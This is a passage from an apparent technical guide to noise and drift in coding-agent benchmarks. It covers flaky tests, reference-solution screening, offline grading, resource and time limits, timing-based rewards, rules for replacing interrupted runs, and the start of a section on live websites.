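The order of the tests matters when one test depends on data left by another. Suppose one test adds a user to a database and the next checks that the database contains exactly one user. Both pass in the usual order, but the second fails if it runs first. An evaluator who runs the tests in parallel can change the order without noticing.

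Tests that depend on the clock often need a fast machine to pass. A test might store an entry that expires after one second and then check that the entry is still there, but on a busy machine more than a second can pass between the two steps. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* repeated the gradings on a second machine, and some of the verdicts that changed involved cache-expiry tests in the web framework Django.

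Concurrency makes a test flaky when the test starts a background operation and checks the result without waiting for the operation to finish. In the same study, an intermittent crash in Teleport, a remote-access program, left a task with no passing required tests. The crash occurred in one of three gradings of the reference solution. The study did not trace the cause, but the crash was in the program's heartbeat code, which sends regular signals in the background.

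A test that calls an outside server fails when the server is slow, blocked or gone. Prime Intellect, a company that prepares training tasks for coding agents, ran the reference solutions in the R2E-Gym task set and dropped the tasks whose solutions failed their tests. Most of the dropped tasks had network- or timing-sensitive tests from aiohttp and Tornado, two Python networking libraries.

Libraries change too, so if a project asks for "version 2 or later" of a library, containers built in March and June may hold different versions. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) describes a task from the astronomy library Astropy that was flaky on some machines and not on others. The developers of SWE-bench could reproduce the flakiness, but Brown's team could not. A preliminary investigation suggested that the cause was libraries without a fixed version.

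The software that reads test results can also cause errors. In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) found that in Scala and related languages, the order and names of tests in the printed output can vary between runs. A program that extracts verdicts from that output may then get the results wrong even when every test behaved as before. Their pipeline instead uses structured report files wherever the project's tools can produce them.

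### How many tasks have flaky tests

The best-known count of problems with flaky tests comes from Brown and colleagues (2024). They sampled 250 candidate solutions for each of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench, and ran the tests repeatedly on the same solutions. Verdicts were inconsistent on 34 problems (11.3%), 25 of them from Django. The study measured how the share of solved problems grows with the number of attempts, and removing the 34 problems did not change that trend.

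On 30 of the 34 problems, even the reference solution sometimes failed. On the other four, the researchers saw flakiness only with the model's solutions. Their two examples of how this can happen involve Python sets. The reference solutions put the items in a fixed order and pass reliably, while some of the model's solutions leave them unordered and pass only when the items happen to come out in the expected order. If the task requires a fixed order, the model's solution has a bug that the tests catch only some of the time; otherwise, the tests are too strict and fail correct work at random. Grading the reference solution would not reveal the problem in either case.

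The re-grading of the Darwin Gödel Machine archive found only one unstable task among 200 from SWE-bench Verified. The two figures are not comparable, for several reasons:

- Brown and colleagues had 250 solutions per problem in which flakiness could appear, while the later study had at most 15 patches per task and graded each three times under normal conditions.
- The later study ran without network access, so tests that need the network failed every time and counted as drift, not as instability.
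- It used fixed images from September 2025, while Brown and colleagues suspected unfixed library versions in at least one of their environments.
- The tasks differ, and human reviewers had already screened those in SWE-bench Verified for unsuitable tests.

So the drop from 11.3% to 0.5% doesn't show that benchmarks became that much more stable.

For SWE-rebench V2, a newer and larger task collection, Badertdinov and colleagues ran each candidate task three times and kept it only if no test outcome changed. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which documents its runs of the benchmark, lists 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its infrastructure, often because their tests need network access or their libraries are incompatible.

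| Tasks | Check | Share affected |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | Repeated gradings of many solutions | 34 of 300 (11.3%) |
| SWE-bench Verified, 200 tasks | Three gradings of each stored patch, without network access | 1 of 200 (0.5%) |
| SWE-bench Verified, all tasks | Reliable execution on Epoch AI's infrastructure | 16 of 500 (3.2%) |
| SWE-rebench V2, 20 languages | Identical test outcomes in three runs | 970 of 33,049 (2.9%) |
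| R2E-Gym subset | Reference solution, with up to ten retries | 56 of 4,578 (1.2%) |

The SWE-rebench V2 figure is the most useful of these for estimating how common flaky suites are, because it covers many projects and measures instability directly. It is probably too low, because three runs can miss a flaky task. If a typical flaky task fails one run in five, three runs will show both a pass and a failure only 48% of the time. The R2E-Gym and Epoch AI figures include tasks that fail every time, so they are not rates of flakiness.

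### Screening with the reference solution

To screen a task, the evaluator grades its reference solution *k* times, each time in a fresh container, and looks for any failure. A test that fails with probability *f* passes all *k* runs, and so escapes, with probability

(1 − *f*)^*k*.

| Runs | Escapes if *f* = 1% | Escapes if *f* = 5% | Escapes if *f* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 86% | 51% |
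| 10 | 90% | 60% | 11% |
| 60 | 55% | 4.6% | under 0.001% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% | under 0.001% |

An evaluator needs about 3/*f* runs to have a 95% chance of catching a flaky test that fails a fraction *f* of the time, which is 60 runs for a test that fails one time in twenty. Builders of benchmarks and training sets usually do far fewer runs. *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark in which agents develop software over a series of milestones, runs each test suite three times, and *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) also uses three runs. *CodeMidas* (2026) uses four runs of the reference solution and two of the starting code.

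Software-testing researchers rerun tests many more times than benchmark builders do. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests* (2026) describes a dataset whose builders ran each of 64,000 tests 100 times. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) used 10,000 executions and still does not claim to have found every rare flaky test. A benchmark doesn't need that many runs, because a test that fails once in 10,000 runs has almost no effect on a score.

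Screening limits the harm a flaky test can do. If a test wrongly fails at rate *f* and the evaluator drops every task that fails at least once in *k* screening runs, the test adds an average false-fail rate of *f*(1 − *f*)^*k* to the benchmark. This average is highest at *f* = 1/(*k* + 1), because tests that fail more often are usually dropped and those that fail less often do little damage. The maximum is 10.5% after three runs, 3.5% after ten and 0.6% after 60. If a tenth of all tasks had such a test, a perfect agent would lose about 1 percentage point after three screening runs, 0.35 points after ten and 0.06 points after 60. Ten runs are therefore enough for many purposes, but not for comparing two agents that are half a point apart.

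Sixty runs are practical for most test suites. Each grading in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* took 21 seconds on average. At that rate, grading 500 reference solutions 60 times each would take about 180 container-hours, or seven to eight hours on 24 containers.

The arithmetic assumes the runs are independent, so the evaluator should spread them over several machines and days, under the load expected in real grading. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* also changes the random seeds and shuffles the test order. Shuffling finds hidden dependencies between tests, but it also rules out tasks that are stable in a fixed order. An evaluator whose grader always runs the tests in the same order can skip the shuffling.

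Evaluators also need to run the tests repeatedly on the starting code. Prime Intellect graded unchanged code several times to find tasks where it got full marks. To find flakiness that depends on the solution, evaluators can also repeatedly grade a few different patches that already passed, ideally from several models. This would have exposed the unordered sets in SWE-bench Lite.

### Repair, removal, votes and retries

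Repairing a flaky test is the best remedy when someone has time for it. A developer can sort a set before comparing it, replace the real clock with a simulated one, wait for a background task to finish, or store a copy of a web page that the test would otherwise fetch. The task then stays in the benchmark and tests the same behavior as before. Language models can make some of these repairs. *FlakyGuard* (2025), a system for Go and Java tests at Uber, gives a model up to 18 chances to repair each test. A person should check such repairs, because the easiest way to stop a test from failing is to make it check less.

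Removing a flaky test is quicker. *SWE-Milestone* drops only the unstable test and keeps the task. This has little effect on the evaluation if the test is one of many pass-to-pass tests, but if it is the only fail-to-pass test, the remaining tests can't show whether the agent solved the problem, and the whole task must be removed.

Removing tasks can change what the benchmark measures. For example, dropping every task with network-sensitive tests leaves fewer tasks about networking. Scores also become harder to compare when evaluators drop different tasks. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, while Epoch AI itself uses 484. An agent that passes 387 of those 484 scores 80.0%, but its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 77.4% to 80.6%, depending on how many of the 16 missing tasks it would pass. The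 actual effect is usually smaller. Epoch AI calculates that excluding those 16 tasks would have changed GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

If a flaky test has to stay, the evaluator can grade each patch several times and combine the verdicts. Brown and colleagues ran the tests 11 times on the flaky problems and took the majority verdict. The table compares the majority rule with other rules for two patches, a correct one that passes 95% of gradings and a wrong one that passes 10% by luck.

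| Rule | Correct patch passes | Wrong patch passes |
|---|---|---|
| One grading | 95% | 10% |
| Any pass in three gradings | 99.99% | 27% |
| Majority of three | 99.3% | 2.8% |
| Majority of 11 | over 99.99% | 0.03% |
| All three gradings | 86% | 0.1% |

Retrying until the patch passes almost eliminates false fails, but it raises the wrong patch's false-pass rate from 10% to 27% with three tries (1 − 0.9³) and to 65% with ten. Checking the rule only with reference solutions would miss this increase. The false passes mostly benefit weaker agents, because they submit more wrong patches.

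A majority vote reduces both errors as long as each grading is right more often than not. If a test fails correct work 60% of the time, a majority vote over 11 gradings fails it 75% of the time. Voting doesn't settle the case of the unordered sets either, because a patch that passes half of its gradings will pass about half of its majority votes. Someone has to read the task and decide whether order matters. If it does, it makes sense to require every grading to pass.

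Voting was especially important for Brown and colleagues because they counted a problem as solved if any of its 250 candidates passed. Suppose that every candidate is wrong but has a 1% chance of passing each grading by luck. If each candidate is graded once, the chance that at least one passes is 92%. If each is graded 11 times and must pass a majority, the chance is practically zero.

Retries are still useful for checking the tasks themselves. Prime Intellect retried failing reference solutions up to ten times to separate flaky tasks from broken ones. *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (2026) did the same with failed jobs in automated builds. One success proves that the failure was not permanent, but it doesn't make the task fit to use. A reference solution that fails four gradings in five still has an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten. Prime Intellect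 therefore also needed the independent second passes it ran to catch noisy tasks.

### Pinned images

An evaluator can avoid most dependency changes by building each task's container image once, with every library installed, and using that image for all agents. Badertdinov and colleagues recorded the exact version of every package after a successful installation, so that others could rebuild the same environment. For SWE-rebench V2, the team released 32,079 finished images, which take up 26.36 tebibytes, or about 0.9 gigabytes per task.

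Identifying an image reliably requires its digest, a checksum of its contents, because maintainers can attach a tag such as "latest" to a new image at any time. In August 2026 they did so for all 200 SWE-bench images that *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* had checked. The test lists need a fixed version too. The maintainers dropped a required Astropy test from one public copy of SWE-bench Verified, but another copy still contained it, so the same patch can pass with one copy and fail with the other.

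Even a fixed image can give different results if the tests use the network. Badertdinov and colleagues warn that outside package servers and other online resources may change or disappear. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* sends package downloads through a local mirror that always supplies the same versions. Grading without any network access is stricter, and it also stops an agent's code from fetching the published fix.

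### Offline grading

Offline grading can itself create false fails. If a correct patch uses a library the image doesn't contain, the code won't build and the patch fails every time. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* tested how often this happens with the offline option of SWE-Bench Pro's original grader. The researchers took patches that the official grader had accepted and graded each three times in each of three settings. The baseline supplied the files a networked grader would have downloaded, the offline setting supplied nothing, and the third setting restored the libraries the patch had requested.

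Of the 312 patches drawn, 281 met the conditions for a fair comparison, and none of them changed from pass to fail when graded offline. But 222 of those were in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, and couldn't have shown a difference because the three settings were identical for those languages. Only the other 59, all in Go, tested the offline option. Zero failures among 59 patches is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 4.95%, the value of *f* at which (1 − *f*)^59 equals 5%. Ruling out a rate of 3% would take 99 patches without a failure. The 4.95% figure also assumes that the patches are independent, but they came from only 25 tasks. If the tasks are the independent units, up to 11.3% of them could contain a patch that the offline grader rejects.

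The researchers then extended the study to 63 more Go tasks to get a better answer, but a flaky test made the extension inconclusive. Two accepted patches each failed one of three offline gradings because of the Teleport crash. The same crash had also hit the reference solution in the baseline setting, where all the necessary libraries were available, and the protocol required every baseline run of a reference solution to pass. The study suggests screening reference solutions for stability before starting any such comparison.

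The clearest failures came from a cache, a stored collection of libraries that the grader can use without a network. The researchers chose 11 Go tasks whose reference solutions change the project's libraries. Without a network, 8 of the 11 reference solutions failed. The researchers then built a cache from the libraries that each reference solution needs, following the method of Lego-RL, a training system for coding agents. With this cache, all 11 passed, and an evaluator who checked nothing else would have concluded that the grader worked correctly.

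Yet the cache caused the grader to reject 6 of 15 accepted alternative patches. On one task, patches from three models each added a version of the semver library that the reference solution didn't use. These patches failed all three gradings with the cache. They passed all three once the researchers supplied the missing library, and so did the other rejected patches. The researchers had picked tasks where they expected this problem, so 6 in 15 is not an estimate for coding benchmarks in general. But the result shows that an offline grader can wrongly fail patches from several models even when it passes all its usual checks.

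An evaluator can avoid this by reading the list of libraries in each submitted patch and adding them to the cache before grading. The project's own package has to stay out of the cache because a later version might contain the fix. Adding the libraries recovered all six rejected patches. The study did not establish that wrong patches would still fail with this method. One patch that the official grader had rejected passed one of three gradings in the restored setting. Nothing in its environment had changed, so the pass was probably ordinary flakiness.

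### Repeatable and still wrong

Screening and voting don't fix tests that are consistently wrong. Brown and colleagues found many of these in CodeContests, a set of programming-competition problems. Some problems allow several correct answers, but the tests accept only one. Other tests use inputs that break the problem's rules, such as a zero where the description specifies a positive number. The researchers ran the solutions that the dataset lists as correct, and for 35 of 122 problems, at least one of those solutions failed.

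SWE-Bench Pro shows how little a stability check can reveal about this kind of error. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, ran the reference solutions several times and dropped every problem that did not pass consistently. They also had people review the tests, and they told agents which function and class names the tests expected. Even so, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the source of the 30% estimate, reports that an automated screen with human supervision found 200 broken tasks among the 731 in the public set, and a separate review by software engineers found 249.

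Besides tests that reject correct work, both reviews found tests that check too little and let incomplete work pass. The engineers labeled poor coverage the main fault on 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the screen. The gap shows that even careful reviewers disagree about what a test should require.

As of October 2026, the original versions of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro are not reliable enough for comparing agents with similar scores. Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed", and OpenAI considers that benchmark no longer informative. OpenAI has also withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. The SWE-Bench Pro maintainers released a revised version with 642 tasks on September 22, 2026, and report that the reference solution passes on all of them.

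## Setting time limits and machine resources

Correct work can fail because the machine runs out of memory or the agent runs out of time. If one agent has tighter limits than another, the two are effectively taking different tests. An evaluator therefore has to choose the limits, enforce them the same way for every agent, and decide in advance how to score an attempt that the infrastructure cuts short.

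### How a container gets memory and processor time

Most evaluators give each task its own container and run many containers on one large machine. The software that manages the containers takes two memory settings for each one, a guaranteed allocation and a hard limit. The machine reserves the guaranteed allocation for that container alone, and the system kills the container if it exceeds the hard limit. A container can use more than its guaranteed allocation, up to the hard limit, when the machine has free memory.

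If both settings have the same value, there is no room for a brief spike. Suppose both are 2 gigabytes, and a correct program uses 1.5 gigabytes of memory except for one second during compilation, when it needs 2.1. The system kills the container in that second and the task fails. With a limit of 4 gigabytes, the program would finish. Spikes often depend on timing, such as whether two processes peak at the same moment, so the same program can finish in one run and fail in the next.

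The system normally slows a container that tries to use more than its share of processor time instead of killing it, so a tight processor limit leads to missed deadlines. Programs can also miscount the processors available to them. In one *Accelerate Bench* run, a fluid simulation detected all 192 processors of the host machine, although its task allowed only four. The simulation took 11 minutes with its default number of threads and 1.5 seconds with four.

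*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a related fault in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 tasks that agents solve through a command line. On one task, a parallel build ran out of memory until the AI company Z.ai capped the number of processor cores visible to the container.

### Anthropic's experiment with six memory and processor settings

The main evidence on resource limits comes from Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026). The company had noticed that its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The benchmark recommends how much memory and processor time each task should get. Anthropic's cluster used that amount as both the allocation and the limit, while the leaderboard's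 hosting service let containers exceed it temporarily.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six settings, from strict enforcement to no cap at all, with the same Claude model, agent software and tasks. It published these figures for three of the settings:

| Setting | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: limit equal to the recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
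| Limit at three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No clear change (*p* = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (*p* < 0.01) |

The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two settings truly produced the same score.

Raising resources up to the threefold setting cut the error rate by 3.7 points but hardly changed the score, because most of the attempts that crashed under strict limits would have failed anyway. Above threefold, the error rate fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every attempt that no longer crashed had passed, that would explain less than half of the rise. Anthropic attributes the rise to approaches that only work with generous resources, such as installing large libraries or running test suites that need a lot of memory.

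Anthropic repeated the test on SWE-bench with 227 problems and 10 attempts at each. Scores rose steadily with memory, but were only 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. A smaller effect makes sense because these tasks need less memory. The evidence is also weaker because the company reports no significance test for this difference. If each memory setting received all 2,270 attempts, the standard error of the difference could be as high as 1.5 points, though it is probably lower because agents pass some problems every time and others never.

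### When a limit favors one agent's habits

In one Terminal-Bench task, `bn-fit-modify`, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on one another. Some language models begin by installing the usual Python data-science libraries. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other language models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which needs far less memory.

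This limit fails the first group of models every time and doesn't affect the second. Because the error is systematic rather than random, averaging more runs would not reduce it. Suppose two agents would each pass 60% of the 89 tasks with ample memory, but under the limit one of them loses five of those passes because it always installs large libraries. That agent would score 5.6 percentage points lower on every run.

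Those five failures are correct verdicts if the benchmark is meant to find agents that work well on small machines, but false fails if it is meant to measure whether an agent can fit a Bayesian network. Either way, the limit has become part of the task, and a score reported without it is hard to interpret. The same caution applies to *BrainBench* (2026), a test of how well models analyze brain-wave recordings, which gave one type of agent 32 gigabytes of memory per task and another type 8.

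### Choosing the limits

Anthropic recommends specifying both a resource allocation and a limit for each task, far enough apart that the task survives brief spikes in use. To choose the limit, an evaluator compares scores when the limit equals the allocation with scores when it is higher. The higher limit should remove most infrastructure errors without clearly changing the score. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the allocation removed about two-thirds of the errors and did not clearly change the score.

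This rule can mislead, because a test with too few runs will also show no clear change. With one run of 89 tasks at each setting, even a true gap of 6 points would often look like chance. It is safer to decide first how large a difference is tolerable and then do enough runs to rule out a larger one. Anthropic's scores varied by almost 2 points across the moderate settings, and the company advises skepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their configurations.

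The threefold figure comes from Anthropic's test of a single benchmark, mainly with its own models. The effect had the same direction for each Claude model, but its size varied. Anthropic saw similar trends with other companies' models but did not test them rigorously. An evaluator should therefore calibrate with several agents, including one that tends to install large libraries.

Buchanan and colleagues used a simpler rule when they repaired Terminal-Bench 2.0 and released it as version 2.1. They measured what the reference solution and the grader needed and, where a limit was too tight, set it to at least 1.5 times that amount. The rule requires no agent runs, and anyone can check it. But it only ensures that the limits are sufficient for the reference solution, so a correct solution that uses more memory can still fail.

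Buchanan and colleagues changed only the time or memory limits on three of the 28 tasks they repaired. The average pass rate across agents rose from 75.0% to 86.7% on one task, from 15.0% to 18.3% on another and from 8.3% to 10.0% on the third. Faults in the rest of the environment can matter more. They cite a report by Z.ai that fixing the task environments, without changing the instructions, raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

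A large gap between allocation and limit can cause failures, because the memory available to a container beyond its allocation depends on how much the other containers are using. Suppose ten containers share a machine with 32 gigabytes, each with an allocation of 2 gigabytes and a limit of 6. If all ten need 4 gigabytes at once, the machine runs out and the system kills some of them, although none has reached its limit. The evaluator can avoid this by running fewer containers in parallel and recording the whole machine's memory use.

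Grading may be less sensitive to resources than the agent's work. Cutting processor time changed almost no verdicts in the re-grading of the Darwin Gödel Machine archive.

### Time limits

A clock limit includes time the agent doesn't control. *AlphaDiana* (2026) notes that the clock covers the model service's response time and the agent software's overhead as well as the agent's own commands. An agent on a slow service can therefore take fewer steps before the deadline.

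How much this matters depends on how tight the limit is. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of all failed attempts under Terminal-Bench 2.1's standard limits had timed out. The share ranged from 18% with Google's agent software, Gemini CLI, to 68% with Anthropic's Claude Code, although the two ran different models.

In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), only 3.8% of runs reached the five-hour limit. Those runs scored 20.7 on average, compared with 33.2 for the rest. Part of that gap is due to task difficulty, since runs on the hardest tasks reached the limit about twice as often as the others. Even if the runs that reached the limit had scored as well as the rest, the overall average would have risen by less than half a point (0.038 × 12.5).

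Longer time limits can change a comparison between agents. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's agent software, Codex, than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's own basic agent. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long, most of the gap closed. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, it shrank from 30 points to 5. Most of Codex's advantage therefore came from working faster. An evaluator who cares how quickly an agent works should keep the short limit, but a score at that limit is weak evidence of which tasks the agent could solve with more time.

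*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, ran several models at a series of time limits. Raising the limit from half to full length added 10 to 11 points for two Claude models but only 4 to 6 for two GPT models. The average gain was 5.8 points larger for the Claude models (95% interval 2.4 to 9.6), so choosing one of these limits over the other would change the gap between the two families by about that much.

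At the shorter limits, the typical GPT run spent 93% to 99% of its time in model calls, compared with 32% to 73% for the Claude models. The more time an agent spends in model calls, the more a slow model service reduces the work it can finish. If every model call took 25% longer, an agent that spends 95% of its time in model calls would finish about 19% less work before the deadline, while one that spends half its time there would finish about 11% less.

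Parallel runs can cause such delays because they compete for the same processors, network connection and model service. Anthropic has also seen pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the model service responds more slowly when traffic is heavy. The company describes this as anecdotal and hasn't measured it. Developers can reserve hardware for their own evaluations, but outside evaluators usually can't, which is one reason for them to spread runs over several days.

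### Limits on tokens and steps

A token limit doesn't penalize an agent for a slow service. Epoch AI allows 2 million tokens of new input and output per task on SWE-bench Verified, plus 20 million tokens that the model rereads from a cache. It checks the total after each turn, and an agent that has exceeded the limit must submit its current work. Only runs with unusual faults, such as an endless loop, have reached these limits.

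Token limits aren't perfectly fair either, because companies split text into tokens and count hidden reasoning differently. A limit on steps favors agents that do more in each step. Neither limit stops a command that hangs, because it uses no tokens and never completes its step. An evaluator who wants to measure ability rather than speed can combine a token limit with a clock limit long enough that only stuck runs reach it.

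The grader needs a time limit too. *s2n-bignum-bench* (2026), in which models write machine-checked proofs about low-level code, set its limits by timing the original human-written proofs with its own grader and adding a safety margin to each time. If a grader keeps timing out, the task itself may be broken. In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026), tests for the same five tasks timed out for both systems it compared, even after it raised the limits to an hour.

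### Checking how much the deadline matters

Evaluators can test shorter time limits without running the agent again. *AlphaDiana* stored the completion time of every attempt and re-scored the same attempts at 17 lower limits, counting a correct answer as a failure if it came too late. This assumes that agents would have worked the same way under a shorter deadline. An exploratory check in *OWE-Bench* supports the assumption on two tasks, where runs given half the time scored about as well as full-length runs had at the halfway point. Re-scoring can't test longer limits, because nobody knows what an interrupted agent would have done next.

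The score also depends on how a benchmark grades attempts that run out of time. Terminal-Bench grades the agent's work as it stands at the deadline, and Buchanan and colleagues found that 11.8% of graded timeouts passed. *TML-Bench* (2026), which gives agents 4, 10 or 20 minutes to build a prediction model, records a timeout even if the agent has already produced a submission file. If a fifth of attempts timed out and 11.8% of those timeouts had passing work, switching between these rules would change the score by 2.4 percentage points.

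### Rewards that are running times

In some benchmarks, agents must make programs faster, and the running time is the reward. Machine noise then directly affects the score, even when the program is correct and runs well within its limits.

The reward in *Accelerate Bench* is 1 − *T*/*B*, where *T* is the new program's running time and *B* is the original's. If the measurement of *T* is off by a small fraction *e*, the reward changes by about

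(*T*/*B*) × *e*.

Timing noise therefore changes the reward most when the speedup is small. A 3% timing error moves the reward by 3 points for a program that is no faster, 1.5 points for one twice as fast and 0.3 points for one ten times as fast.

Very fast programs can have noisier running times, because a brief interruption takes up a larger share of a short run. In one test, the total running time of an optimized program varied by 14.5% between rounds. On a single workload, its repeated timings typically varied by 34%, compared with 3.5% for the original program. An evaluator who measures noise only on the original program would badly underestimate the noise in the optimized one. Under the reward formula, however, a 14.5% timing error on a program 20 times faster than the original changes the reward by only about 0.7 points.

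Errors in timing the original program also affect the reward. When the researchers recalculated rewards with every baseline time raised by 1%, 50 correct programs went from no reward to a positive one.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, reran the reference solutions of three performance-optimization benchmarks. They ran each task's solution three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine, for a total of 12 replays per task. Each benchmark has a rule for how clear a speedup must be. GSO, for example, normally requires the reference solution to run at least 1.2 times as fast as the original on every selected test.

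| Benchmark | Tasks | Faster than the original in all 12 replays | Met the benchmark's rule in all 12 replays | Median change in running time | Typical variation between replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.2% | 3.8 points |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% | 1.4 points |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.0% | 2.4 points |

SWE-Perf did worst even though its timings varied least. Its reference solutions barely change the running time, so a little noise can hide the improvement. Using tasks with larger possible speedups would help more than better hardware.

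Only 39 GSO tasks passed all 12 replays, but this is a demanding test. A solution that meets the rule 95% of the time would do so in all 12 replays only 54% of the time, if the replays were independent. The other 63 tasks may therefore still be useful, but an evaluator should check them on the machine that will produce the scores.

How a benchmark combines task scores can magnify a single error. SWE-fficiency takes the harmonic mean of each agent's speedups relative to the reference solutions, which gives very low results a large weight. An agent that matches the reference on all 498 tasks scores 1. If an infrastructure error makes one of its solutions count as no speedup, on a task where the reference is 100 times faster than the original code, the score falls to 498/597, or 0.83. In GSO, which counts passes, the same error would lower the score by 1/102. Chen and colleagues found that each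 agent's ten worst tasks carried 58.5% to 82.8% of the weight in its SWE-fficiency score.

To reduce timing noise, *Accelerate Bench* alternates runs of the original program and the agent's version on the same machine, so that a slow period affects both. It also reserves whole processor cores for each test and turns off the network. One of its tasks further reduces noise by timing each program seven times after a warm-up run. Even with these precautions, judging the same programs again changed the overall score by about 1.5 points.

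### Scoring a run that the infrastructure ended

When a server crashes or a connection drops during a run, the evaluator can count the run as a failure, leave it out of the score, or rerun it. This choice can change a score by several points.

Counting every such run as a failure is simple, but it penalizes the agent for faults in the evaluation setup. This does little harm to a comparison if the same faults affect every agent. For example, the five test timeouts in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* lowered both systems' scores by the same amount.

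Faults often affect only some of the agents being compared. In *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, some agents failed to install in certain containers. Terminus-2 doesn't need to be installed in the container, so it was unaffected, and counting the installation errors as failures would have given it an advantage.

Leaving runs out assumes that they would have scored like the others. *AOS-Bench* (2026) lost 36 of 1,345 trials before grading, mostly through faults such as startup errors, and left them unscored. It lost 31 of the 665 trials (4.7%) in which agents worked on single tasks under heavy workloads, but only five of the other 680 (0.7%). If heavy workloads are harder, leaving out the lost trials makes the average too high.

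The effect grows with the share of lost trials. Buchanan and colleagues removed about 27% of trials as infrastructure errors before analyzing why agents fail. Suppose 60% of the remaining trials pass, but 40% of the lost trials would have passed. The true pass rate is then 54.6%, and leaving out the lost trials overstates it by 5.4 points.

Replacing an interrupted run is usually the best choice, provided that the evaluator fixes the rule in advance. In *Accelerate Bench*, a run stopped by an infrastructure or model-service failure gets no score, and the result of a planned replacement counts, whatever it is. In the original version of the benchmark, eight agents had 768 scored runs, and such failures ended another 345.

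A loose replacement rule gives agents extra chances. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) describes evaluation software that restarted the whole attempt after any error, up to five times, with a new random seed each time. Suppose an agent passes half its attempts, gives a wrong answer in 30% and crashes because of its own mistakes in the other 20%. Its true pass rate is 50%, but if it gets another attempt after every crash, up to five in total, it will score 62.5%.

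*InfraBench* (2026), in which agents repair computer systems, discards and retries any attempt that hits an error during setup. Once the agent starts work, the attempt counts whatever happens, so an agent can't earn a retry by breaking its own environment. If it damages the environment so badly that the grader can't run, the attempt scores zero. This rule is easy to apply, but it also penalizes the agent when a server crashes halfway through, even if the agent didn't cause the crash.

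*BrainBench* replaces a run if the model service or container software fails, but scores a run that ends because of invalid code or excessive computation. This is fairer to the agent, but someone has to determine the cause of the error from the logs.

Memory kills and timeouts are hard to classify because either the agent or the setup may be at fault. *Accelerate Bench* scores both as agent failures. *HippoCamp* (2026), which tests agents on personal files, reruns an attempt after a hard timeout, which favors slow agents. Scoring these events as failures is reasonable only if the limits leave enough room. Under Anthropic's strict setting, doing so would have penalized agents for brief memory spikes.

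A run can also end because the model's provider refuses to continue. In *Accelerate Bench*, safety filters stopped Claude Opus 5.5 on three of the 32 tasks. Its score was 59.4% with those runs counted as zero and 65.6% on the other 29 tasks. Publishing both scores lets readers use the lower one if they would face the same filters, or the higher one if they want to know how well the model optimizes programs.

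Before the first run, the evaluator should write down which errors justify replacing a run and how many replacements are allowed. The evaluator should decide whether to replace a run based on the logs, never the score. The published results should include the number of errors for each agent and cause, so readers can see whether one agent lost more runs than another.

### Reporting missing tasks

Sometimes a task won't run on the evaluator's machines. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI evaluated o3 and o4-mini on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems.

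An agent that passes 334 of 477 tasks scores 70.0%, but its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%. In general, for *k* passes on *n* of *N* tasks, the full score lies between

*k*/*N* and (*k* + *N* − *n*)/*N*.

This range is as wide as the share of missing tasks, here 4.6 points. It is not a confidence interval, and more runs of the same 477 tasks would not narrow it. The true value is unlikely to be at either end. Of the 16 tasks that Epoch AI leaves out of its own evaluations, 11 had been solved in at least one run on a public leaderboard, so most of them are solvable.

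An evaluator comparing two agents that ran different sets of tasks should use only the tasks that both attempted. This requires everyone to publish which tasks they left out. The lasting solution is to repair the environments, as Anthropic did before its later models ran all 500 tasks.

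## Testing on live websites or on copies of them

Web agents usually work on websites that other people run. The owner of a shop or booking site can change its pages at any time and block visitors that look automated. An evaluator can test on the live site or build a copy that stays the same. Live tests have more noise and drift, while copies leave out some of the difficulties the agent will meet in use.

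### What changes on a live site

Temporary changes to a website add noise. For example, a server returns errors for a few minutes, a page loads slowly, or a shop sells out of an item and restocks it the next day.

Other changes last and cause drift. If a site drops a feature, hides its search box behind an icon, or deletes the article that contained the answer, every later run tests the agent on a different task.

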